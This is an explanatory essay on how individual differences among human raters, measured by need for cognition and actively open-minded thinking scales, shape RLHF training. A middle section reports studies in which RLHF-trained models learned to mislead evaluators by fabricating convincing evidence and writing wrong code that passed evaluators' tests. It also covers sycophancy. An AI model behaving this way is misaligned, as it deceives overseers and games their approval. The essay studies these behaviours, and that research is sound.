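# Individual differences among human raters and what they mean for feedback-based training of AI

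## How differences among raters enter a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices, fit a second model to predict them, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the second. Raters differ in how carefully they read, what they know, and how easily a confident but wrong answer persuades them. Psychologists have questionnaires for two traits that might be related to these differences: need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, and actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to consider evidence against one's own opinion. How much either trait could matter depends on how raters' mistakes affect training.

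### From a choice to a reward

After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model only continues the text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three standard steps that follow. Developers first train the model on example answers, so that it responds to questions. They then collect comparisons from raters and use them to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the kinds of answer that scored well. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because a model that moves too far from it tends to exploit flaws in the reward model.

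*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, but that preference does not show whether the rater knew the right name, liked the longer answer or trusted its cautious tone. Training will raise the reward model's scores for whatever features the preferred answers tend to share. Some rating interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers usually reduce this to a plain choice before training.

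RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, developers increasingly train on the result of the check. AI judges also make some of the comparisons that human raters used to make. Of the open preference datasets listed in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture use AI judges, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use human raters. According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI judgments in the latest commercial models is unknown.

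### Rater precision

The standard reward model rests on a formula for how people choose between two answers, A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

The terms rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers, meaning their underlying quality on a scale with no natural unit. Only the difference between them matters. The remaining term, β, is the rater's precision, or how closely that person's choices follow that difference. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a rater with β near zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β nearly always picks the better answer.

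Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's. A rater with β = 2 chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. A rater with β = 0.5 chooses A only 62% of the time. The two raters would differ less on an easy pair with a gap of 10, where both would almost always choose A.

The usual practice is to use one fixed β for all feedback, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes, so a careless rater's click counts as much as a careful rater's. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating people's β is particularly harmful to the learned reward. Some methods, such as those in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) and *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), use a separate β for each rater.

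### Random error, shared error and taste

Raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake. For example, a tired rater might misread a sentence or click on the wrong side. These errors are random, in the sense that one rater's mistake doesn't help predict the next rater's, and a low β describes them well.

Other disagreement involves no error. Lambert gives an example of two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation: one tells the user to practise and stop overthinking, and the other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through. Attentive raters can reasonably differ over which is better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a large preference dataset, reports that differences over tone, informativeness and safety persisted even under a structured protocol. Adding raters to such a question gives a more exact estimate of what most of them like, but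 it does not uncover a correct answer.

Shared error pushes raters in the same wrong direction, so it may produce very little disagreement. For example, an invented statistic can impress nearly everyone who lacks the time to check it. In the formula, this is a bonus for the wrong answer. Suppose again that A is better by 1, but every rater gives B an extra 1.5 for being persuasive. The perceived gap is then −0.5, and a rater with β = 2 chooses A only 27% of the time. The table shows how often a majority vote picks A as the panel grows, if the raters choose independently.

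| Raters voting | β = 0.5, no bonus | β = 2, no bonus | β = 2, bonus of 1.5 for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 88% | 27% |
| 11 | 80% | over 99% | 5% |
| 101 | over 99% | over 99% | under 0.01% |

Random error averages out slowly in a majority vote. Eleven raters with β = 0.5 are still right less often than one rater with β = 2. Shared error does not average out, so a larger panel of raters who share it is more likely to be wrong. The outcome is similar for a reward model, although it does not take votes. If the model is fitted with β = 1, the choices of the β = 0.5 raters give a reward gap of 0.5 in favour of A, which is smaller than the true gap but has the right sign. The choices of the raters who give the bonus produce a gap of −1, so the reward model scores B above A, and the final step of training moves the language model towards answers like B.

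Greater precision makes matters worse in this case, because a precise rater follows the mistaken impression more consistently. With the same bonus, raters with β = 0.5 would choose A 44% of the time, compared with 27% for the precise raters. Consistency and agreement are therefore weak evidence of accuracy. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels produced by people and AI systems, is designed to allow for the possibility that judges agree because they share a bias.

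*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compared random and consistent rating errors in simulation. The study trained models to predict human preferences from the scores of several AI judges, and then corrupted the human ratings. With random noise in 30% of the ratings, the models still explained more than half of the variation in preferences. Consistent shifts up or down the scale did more damage, as did, especially, squeezing ratings into a narrow part of it. The explained share fell below 40% when half of the ratings were corrupted in these ways. Because the amounts of corruption differ, these figures are better evidence that consistent errors do more damage than of how much more they do.

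*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* collects evidence that raters favour longer answers, lists, bold text and replies that match the user's views. The preference for matching views is one route to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) connects sycophancy to a bias in preference data. Shared errors may also come from raters' temporary states rather than their lasting traits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesises that long exposure to the material shifts raters towards replies that validate the user unconditionally. It offers predictions for testing this but no results yet.

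### Wrong answers that raters approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to show directly, with human evaluators, that training on flawed judgments can make wrong answers more convincing. They trained small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

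One task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the programming task had ten students who had used Python. Wen and colleagues had already dropped recruits who did badly in a trial round, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model.

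For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The other was trained on people's judgments of arguments about reading questions. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how evaluators had worked in a pilot study.

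| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. For reading with general preferences, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, gives a change in correctness of −1.8, alongside the 9.4-point gain in approval. The false positive rate in the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the rise.

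The evaluators were still trying. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540). But training had changed the outputs. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued steadily for one answer, where the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and false positives increased far less, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

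Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading set-ups and for 90% in programming. This looks like shared error, but about a quarter of the evaluators on the reading task did not get worse. We cannot tell from the study whether they had some lasting resistance or happened to receive easier items. Wen and colleagues list the lack of evaluators with varying capabilities as a limitation.

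The main dispute concerns how realistic the training was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the effect. In the reading task, the program cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only learn which answers sounded right. After Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the reward model and the language model, switched to a newer language model and changed the prompts, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model and prompts but still cut the stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared.

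The critics tested one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human study. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of the design, since real evaluators often cannot check a long text either. The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models by default, and the effect sizes in the table are a poor guide to what would happen in a well-run pipeline. It does much less to weaken the finding that screened, paid and fairly skilled people approved up to 70% of the wrong answers from a model whose training had rewarded plausibility.

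Later work supports that narrower reading. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for how far it changed people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. The experiment rewarded persuasion deliberately, so it doesn't show how often ordinary ratings do the same. Better guidance, a stronger starting model and a reward that took account of the strategy used reduced the misaligned behaviour and also made the models more persuasive.

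### Measuring differences between raters

Claims about traits and accuracy rest on two statistics. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. If raters choose correctly 75% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and their scores follow a bell curve, then about two-thirds of them score between 67% and 83%. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. It runs from −1 (one falls exactly in step as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise exactly in step). If a questionnaire correlates with accuracy at r = 0.3, then people who score one standard deviation above average on the questionnaire will on average be 0.3 standard deviations more accurate than the average rater, which is 2.4 points in this example. The square of the correlation, here 9%, is the share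 of the variation in accuracy that can be predicted from the questionnaire score. A correlation does not show that one quantity causes the other.

In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.49 with the programs' actual correctness but at 0.63 with one another. If their errors had been independent, two evaluators' verdicts would have correlated at only 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. The higher correlation suggests that the evaluators shared errors. A likely source is their common method of writing only a few simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program.

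Some error also arises after the raters have finished. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features such as length and list formatting had an average correlation of 0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models and −0.12 with those of people. The negative correlation for people is hard to reconcile with the evidence that raters reward these features. If the paper's findings hold generally, better raters would remove only part of the problem.

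Developers can deal with random error by buying more ratings, and they need to buy fewer if the raters are precise. To reduce shared error, they need raters who do not share it, or conditions that make it less likely. In the worked example, if half of the raters gave the persuasive answer no bonus, 57% of all choices would favour the correct answer, and a large mixed panel would choose it. That helps only if developers can find such raters in advance. Do stable traits, particularly need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking, predict how noisily a person rates, or how far a persuasive wrong answer will sway them?

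## What need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking are, and how they are measured

Researchers measure need for cognition (NFC) and actively open-minded thinking (AOT) with short questionnaires. People rate how well each statement describes them or how much they agree with it, and their score is the total or average of these ratings.

### Need for cognition

The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty defined need for cognition in 1982 as the "tendency to engage in and enjoy thinking". *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018) reports that the two psychologists wrote 45 statements and kept the 34 that separated university faculty, whom they expected to score high, from assembly-line workers, whom they expected to score low. The two groups presumably also differed in schooling, so the scale may partly measure education.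 In a British sample of 299 people, need for cognition correlated with level of education at 0.30.

Most researchers now use an 18-item version from 1984, which correlated at 0.95 with the 34-item version. Respondents rate statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic of me) to 5 (extremely characteristic of me). Half of the statements, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", indicate a low need for cognition, so researchers reverse their scores before adding everything up. *A voxel‐based morphometry study on gray matter correlates of need for cognition* used the 34-item version, which also has a statement about wanting to think more about a task than the job requires.

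Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues cut the scale from 18 items to the six that best distinguished between people. The short version takes about 43 seconds on average, compared with 115 for the full scale. Its scores correlated with those of the full scale at 0.93 in Britain and 0.96 in the United States, but these correlations are inflated because the full scale includes the same six items. After a correction for the overlap, they were 0.77 and 0.85.

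The six-item version had a reliability (how consistently people answer the different items) of 0.86 in Britain and 0.90 in the United States, compared with 0.91 and 0.94 for the full scale. A reliability of 0.86 implies that about 14% of the variation in scores is noise, and that a typical person's score is off by around 0.37 standard deviations (the square root of 0.14). A difference of half a standard deviation between two raters is therefore no bigger than the usual error in such a comparison. Scores this reliable are good enough for comparing groups, but they distinguish individual raters only roughly.

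### Actively open-minded thinking

Jonathan Baron named and described actively open-minded thinking in the 1980s. In Baron's account, its main purpose is to avoid myside bias, the tendency to judge claims more leniently when they fit one's own views. Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used questionnaire to measure it in 1997. They took the trait to include reflecting before deciding, wanting good reasons for one's actions, tolerating uncertainty, and looking for information that might prove one wrong.

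*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) describes how the questionnaire has changed. The 1997 version combined new items with others from existing scales of dogmatism, openness and black-and-white thinking. A 1999 study added nine items about revising one's beliefs, and by 2007 the scale had 41 items. Stanovich, West and Toplak later removed most of the borrowed items to make a 30-item version for a battery of rationality tests. The current version has 13 items, 12 of them from the 30-item scale. Stanovich and Toplak replaced the word "belief" in these, usually with "opinion", because religious respondents seemed to read it differently from others.

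Respondents rate each item from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly), with no neutral option. Agreeing that "A person should always consider new information" raises the score. Agreeing that "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" or "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions" lowers it. Eleven of the 13 AOT items are general claims about good thinking and two are about the respondent, whereas NFC items describe the respondent's own likes and habits. Baron therefore treats an AOT score as a sign of which standards a person endorses, and warns that people may not meet those standards when they are strongly committed to a view. A rater can sincerely agree that people should weigh contrary evidence and still fail to do so after making many comparisons in a day.

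Stanovich and Toplak put the reliability of the 13-item version at 0.84. They estimated this from earlier answers to 12 of the items and then reworded some of those items, so a new sample may give a slightly different figure. Other short versions are less reliable. The ten-item version in *Susceptibility to poor arguments* had a reliability of 0.66.

The versions also differ in content. Stanovich and Toplak label seven of their 13 items as being about revising opinions, compared with ten of the 41 in 2007. *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2020) used eight items, all about whether beliefs or opinions should change with the evidence. In an analysis of the 41-item scale, the revision items accounted for most of the scale's relation to superstitious thinking, and the other groups of items contributed little. Two studies that report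 results for AOT may therefore have measured somewhat different things.

### Four invented raters

Suppose a user asks whether it costs less overall to repay a loan over three years or five, at the same interest rate. One answer recommends five years because the monthly payments are smaller. The other recommends three years because less interest builds up. The second answer is right, but the first is fluent and its reason sounds sensible.

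Ada is high in need for cognition (NFC) and low in actively open-minded thinking (AOT). She loves hard problems but never changes her opinions, so if she liked the first answer when she read it, she may put all her effort into finding arguments for it. Ben is low in NFC and high in AOT. He finds arithmetic a chore, but he sees that the second answer contradicts his first impression and goes back to find out why.

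Carla was excellent at mathematics at school but has little inclination to use that ability. She wants to get through the batch, so she picks the answer that looks right. Dan wants to work out the cost and would accept whatever answer he got, but he doesn't understand how interest builds up. He would score well on both questionnaires but might still choose the wrong answer.

Need for cognition (NFC) and actively open-minded thinking (AOT) correlated at 0.37 in Pennycook and colleagues' validation studies. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size means that about 38% of people are above average on one trait and below average on the other. A developer who measured only NFC would therefore often be wrong about a rater's AOT.

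Openness to experience and intellectual humility are easy to confuse with NFC and AOT. Openness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, is a broad wish to explore and have new experiences. It correlated at 0.45 with the six-item NFC scale. The two also share some content. Stanovich and Toplak removed an openness item about enjoying "mind-twister" puzzles from the AOT scale because it was closer to NFC. Intellectual humility, or recognising that one's own views may be wrong, is closer to AOT. But a humble rater could get the loan question wrong by deferring to whichever answer sounded more expert, without weighing the reasons for either. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* measured humility, AOT, NFC and cognitive reflection separately.

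Some papers, including *Cognitive styles and psi* (Pehlivanova, Weiler and Greyson, 2024), use "NFC" for need for closure, which is a different trait from need for cognition. Need for closure is a preference for any definite answer over uncertainty.

### Typical behaviour and maximum performance

An intelligence test measures maximum performance, because people know that each question has a right answer and try to find it. The NFC and AOT questionnaires measure typical behaviour, meaning how people usually approach things when nobody is pushing them. *Cognitive Style Shaped by Framing* similarly distinguishes ability, which sets the highest level a person can reach, from cognitive style, which is how they approach a task. It adds that more ability is always better, whereas no single style suits every task. For example, a rater who kept looking for further considerations on every item might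 not finish the batch.

Rating is long, repetitive work with little supervision, so a rater's typical behaviour may be more useful to know. An intelligence test would pick out Carla as the best of the four. However, questionnaires depend on people describing themselves accurately, and job applicants have a reason not to.

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) falls between the two. Shane Frederick's original version, published in 2005, has three short problems. In one of them, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the test-taker must say how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the number that first comes to mind is 100.

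The CRT has right and wrong answers, like an ability test, but its arithmetic is simple, and many people fail because they stop at the first number they think of. Scores therefore also depend on typical behaviour. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* explains that willingness to think and ability each limit performance, since unwilling people don't use the ability they have and extra effort doesn't help people who lack it. *Slower is not always better* describes a model in which AOT and numerical ability both determine CRT scores.

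A low CRT score could therefore belong to Carla or to Dan. A developer would want to know which, because better pay or a slower pace might help Carla but would not help Dan. The CRT cannot replace the questionnaires either. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between the CRT and NFC, similar to earlier results of 0.22 to 0.28, and Pennycook and colleagues' AOT items correlated with the CRT at 0.35. Measurement error lowers these correlations somewhat. The five-item reflection test in *Susceptibility to poor arguments* had a reliability of only 0.57.

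### One trait or several

The largest analysis of the NFC scale doesn't support the idea that liking hard problems and persisting with them are two separate traits. Some studies have divided the scale along roughly those lines, for example into cognitive effort, preference for complexity and desire for understanding. *Short-Scale Construction Using Meta-Analytic Ant Colony Optimization* (Schroeders et al., 2024) combined 87 samples, with 90,215 people who had answered the 18 items. It used factor analysis, which sorts items into groups, called factors, according to how closely the answers rise and fall together. The analysis found two factors, which correlated at 0.59, but one contained the positively worded items and the other the negatively worded ones.

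Schroeders and colleagues think the best explanation is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. On this view, the scale measures one trait, but this tendency distorts the scores. This is consistent with an earlier experiment, in which the answers came closer to fitting a single factor when researchers worded all the items in the same direction.

This habit can affect individual scores a lot. The six-item NFC scale has four positive items and two negative ones. Someone who marked every item "extremely characteristic of me" would average 3.67, almost the same as the American sample's 3.69, and a developer who looked only at the total would think this person was typical. The 13-item AOT scale has eight reversed items, so someone who agreed strongly with everything would average 2.9 out of 6 and look rather closed-minded.

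Thinking styles seem to be several traits rather than a single scale from intuitive to analytic. The 4-Component Thinking Styles Questionnaire was developed from 265 items in 15 existing questionnaires, including those for NFC and AOT. In one study, 774 people answered random selections of these items and took the CRT, and the 50 items that correlated with the CRT at 0.21 or more were kept. Five further studies, with 1,196 people, reduced these to 24 items in four groups: actively open-minded thinking, close-minded thinking (seeing truth as black and white), preference for intuitive thinking, and preference for effortful thinking, which is very close to need for cognition. The four groups were moderately correlated, but a model with four separate factors consistently fitted the answers.

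The method has two limitations. Items had to correlate with the CRT to pass the first round, so the developers could have missed any style unrelated to it. All six items in each group are also worded in the same direction, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, may account for some of the pattern. *Thinking Styles (And How We Measure Them) Matter* (Ballová Mikušková, Kohút and colleagues, 2025) addressed the second limitation by testing the model with a version that balances the wording.

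*Types of analytic thinkers* (2025) grouped people by their whole pattern of scores and reached a similar view. It recommends measuring each component separately rather than combining AOT, NFC and CRT scores into one number, a fairly common practice that risks putting people in the wrong category. Ada and Ben could easily get the same combined score, though they would make quite different mistakes.

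### How stable the traits are

If developers choose raters by a trait, the raters' scores should stay in roughly the same order over time. Researchers usually check this with the retest correlation, which is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. *Teachers' Educational Beliefs and Need for Cognition* cites a retest correlation of 0.89 for the Turkish version of the 18-item NFC scale. Studies that follow people for years find less stability.

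Most of these studies are about children. *The Development of Need for Cognition in Elementary to Secondary Education* (Matthes, Keller and Preckel, 2026) followed 8,410 pupils in Luxembourg for six years, starting at about age eight. Their need for cognition scores two years apart correlated at only 0.24 to 0.30. Older pupils are probably a better guide to adult raters. An earlier study, summarised by Matthes and colleagues, tested 476 pupils who were about 16 at the start and found retest correlations of 0.62 to 0.76 over one year and 0.59 over two and a half years.

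The main evidence on adults comes from *A longitudinal study on the stability of the need for cognition* (Bruinsma and Crutzen, 2018), which analysed five waves of answers from 5,746 people between 2008 and 2014. Average scores hardly changed on a seven-point scale, rising by 0.24 among people aged 24 or under and falling by 0.06 among those aged 25 to 49 and by 0.10 among those aged 50 or over. Individual scores may still have changed a lot, because increases for some people could offset decreases for others.

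Bruinsma and Crutzen also report correlations over time of 0.11 to 0.19, which Matthes and colleagues list as evidence of low stability. We would be cautious about that reading because these are autoregressive correlations from growth models, which usually include a separate starting level and trend for each person. The correlation then measures only how much people's deviations from their own trends carry over from one wave to the next, so it can be close to zero even if people keep almost the same rank order for years.

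NFC looks stable enough for a score to still be informative a year later, at least in people in their late teens or older. A developer who relied on a score for longer than that would do well to retest raters. There is less evidence about the stability of AOT. Stanovich and Toplak report an internal consistency of 0.84, which shows that people answer the 13 items consistently on one occasion, but they don't report a retest correlation.

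### Ability and the rationality battery

Both traits overlap with cognitive ability. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues list intelligence among the positive correlates of NFC, and Matthes and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.20 between NFC and academic achievement. A developer who can already test raters' ability therefore needs to know whether the questionnaires add any information beyond those tests.

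The broadest evidence on AOT comes from the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a battery of 20 subtests on skills ranging from reasoning about probability to avoiding overconfidence. Stanovich, West and Toplak made the 30-item AOT scale for this battery. Stanovich and Toplak report that AOT scores correlated with all 20 subtests and, on 17 of them, predicted some variation that cognitive ability did not.

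AOT adds less to the prediction of subtest scores because it overlaps with ability. Suppose ability correlates with a subtest at 0.5, AOT correlates with it at 0.4, and the two correlate with each other at 0.3. Ability alone predicts 25% of the variation in subtest scores, and AOT alone 16%. Together they predict 32%, so AOT adds only 7 percentage points. On the three remaining subtests, Stanovich and Toplak found that AOT added nothing detectable after they accounted for ability.

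They attribute the result to traps that the subtests contain and intelligence tests lack. In a well-known example, people read that Linda is deeply concerned with social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The description makes the second option seem more likely, but it cannot be, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. To answer correctly, people have to hold back their first response and then think through an alternative. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that AOT items measure the inclination to do this.

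The loan question has a similar trap, which is a reason to expect AOT to help raters. The count of 17 out of 20 is weaker support than it sounds, because it doesn't show how large the added contributions were and the same research group built both the battery and the AOT scale. The result is also for the 30-item version, although the 13-item version shares most of its content. AOT also doesn't predict who avoids myside bias, the one thing Baron's definition would lead us to expect it to predict.

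## Whether the traits predict accurate judgment

A rater's accuracy score, the percentage of judgments they get right, depends on both how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones and how willing they are to approve answers in general. A trait could be related to either. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure the two separately.

### Truth sensitivity and acceptance threshold

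Suppose raters mark single answers as correct or incorrect. A rater's hit rate is the share of right answers that the rater approves, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater approves. Signal detection theory combines these rates into two measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Truth sensitivity, d′, is 0 for a rater who approves wrong answers as often as right ones, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The acceptance threshold, c, is positive for a rater who tends to reject answers, negative for one who tends to approve them and 0 for one with neither tendency.

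The table shows three invented raters who each judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 90% | 20% | 85% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Farid | 50% | 20% | 65% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Grace | 90% | 60% | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |

Elena and Farid approve the same share of wrong answers, but Farid also rejects half of the right ones, so his d′ is much lower. A developer who checked only how often they approved wrong answers would think they were equally good. Farid and Grace have the same accuracy, but Farid is too strict and Grace is too lenient. Grace would do a little better if she were stricter. With no leaning either way, she would get about 70% of her judgments right, which is the most her d′ of 1.03 allows.

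The threshold matters less in comparisons, which supply most RLHF data, because a rater's general willingness to approve applies equally to both answers and cancels out. If the rater's impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the chance of picking the right answer from a pair depends only on d′, and would be 93% for Elena, 72% for Farid and 77% for Grace. Truth sensitivity therefore plays much the same role as rater precision, β, and a trait that predicts it would be useful for choosing raters. A trait that predicts only the threshold would be useful mainly where raters approve or reject answers one at a time.

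### Political headlines and vaccine claims

In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) used these measures to study 15 traits. They recruited people from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and accepted only those with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier jobs. In the first study, 141 Democrats and 133 Republicans read 80 political headlines and said whether each was true or false to the best of their knowledge. Half of the headlines were true. Among both the true and the false headlines, half favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. In the second study, 222 people, most of them British, judged true and false statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Of the participants, 122 were in favour of the vaccines and 100 were against them.

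The 15 traits included actively open-minded thinking (AOT), measured with the 13-item questionnaire, and performance on a seven-item Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), in which four items require no arithmetic. They did not include need for cognition (NFC).

People had difficulty telling true political headlines from false ones. They accepted 46% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones, and their average d′ was 0.52. They did better on the vaccine statements, accepting 66% of the true ones and 24% of the false ones, with an average d′ of 1.21. The table gives the correlations with the CRT and AOT. Myside bias here is the difference between a person's acceptance threshold for statements that fit their views and for statements that do not. A higher score means more bias.

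| Correlation with | CRT, politics | AOT, politics | CRT, vaccines | AOT, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Truth sensitivity (d′) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | 0.02 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Myside bias | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

The CRT and AOT each predicted truth sensitivity (d′) in both studies. This is the best evidence that AOT is associated with better judgment, because it rules out the possibility that open-minded people simply reject more of everything. Open-minded people were slightly stricter in the politics study, which may explain why AOT predicted false alarms better than the CRT did, although the two predicted d′ about equally well. But the link between AOT and strictness was no longer statistically significant after Hubeny and colleagues controlled for political party, and it did not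 appear in the vaccine study.

The correlations are modest. In the politics study, someone one standard deviation above average on AOT would pick the true headline from a pair about 68% of the time, compared with 64% for the average person. With samples of this size, the true correlation between AOT and d′ could plausibly be from 0.17 to 0.39 for politics and from 0.25 to 0.48 for vaccines. These ranges are too wide to establish whether AOT or the CRT is the better predictor.

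It is also unclear whether a developer would gain much by using both the CRT and AOT. Hubeny and colleagues fitted a model to four of their measures: the CRT, AOT, belief in conspiracies, and a tendency to find meaningless sentences profound. The model separated what the measures had in common from what was specific to each. The common factor, which they call reflective open-mindedness, predicted d′ in both studies, but what was specific to AOT or to the CRT did not do so consistently. Stanovich and Toplak did find that AOT predicted performance beyond cognitive ability on most of their rationality subtests, so it is still unclear how much AOT adds, at least for judging whether claims are true.

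People who scored higher on AOT or the CRT did not show less myside bias, and the bias was large. In the politics study, people's thresholds for headlines that suited their own party and for those that suited the other party differed by 0.66 on average. With that difference, someone with average sensitivity and an average overall threshold would accept roughly 38% of the false headlines that suited their party, but only 17% of those that suited the other one. Hubeny and colleagues also calculated each person's scores from half of the headlines and used those scores to predict which false headlines the person believed in the other half. Adding myside bias to a model that already included d′ and c improved the predictions.

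Before the first study, Hubeny and colleagues expected 10 of the 15 traits to be related to myside bias. None was reliably related to it in both studies. In the politics study, people high in AOT were slightly more biased, but this link shrank to 0.05 after adjusting for party. In the vaccine study, the correlation between AOT and bias was −0.12, which was in the expected direction but too small to distinguish from zero. A possible explanation Hubeny and colleagues mention is that AOT reduces bias only when people hold their beliefs weakly. If so, AOT might still help with the many rating tasks that don't involve anyone's convictions. A developer could not use these questionnaires to find raters who are impartial about politics or vaccines.

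High scorers on the CRT may even be a little more partisan in judging headlines. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled the original data from 31 American studies, with 11,561 people and 256,337 judgments. People were more inclined to accept headlines that suited their party, and somewhat more so if they had high CRT scores. One theory is that people who reason well are also good at finding reasons to believe what they like. Sultan and colleagues advise caution, because the effect was small and some large studies have not found it.

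### Larger samples and easier headlines

Sultan and colleagues confirm the link between the CRT and truth sensitivity on a much larger scale. On their measure, the average person's truth sensitivity was 1.19, and it rose with CRT score, with a coefficient of 0.66. That coefficient is not a correlation, so it can't be compared directly with the figures in the table. High scorers were also a little more inclined to call any headline false. Formal education made no detectable difference to truth sensitivity, but more educated people were slightly more inclined to accept headlines as true. A degree is therefore a poor substitute for either test, although specialists may be better at judging claims in their own subject.

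The largest correlation for AOT comes from Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023), in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*. They built a test of 20 headlines, half real and half fake, and scored people on how many they classified correctly. In a sample of 3,479 Americans, the score correlated at 0.49 with AOT and 0.29 with the CRT, a difference too large to attribute to chance in a sample of that size.

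There are two reasons to expect a lower figure among working raters. One is that many of the test's fake headlines may resemble conspiracy theories, while few of the errors that raters have to catch do. GPT-2, a language model, wrote the headlines using examples from several sources, including questionnaires about conspiracy theories. In Hubeny and colleagues' vaccine study, belief in conspiracies had the strongest correlation with d′, at −0.48. A test with many conspiracy-like headlines may therefore partly measure whether people reject conspiracy theories, which open-minded thinkers tend to do.

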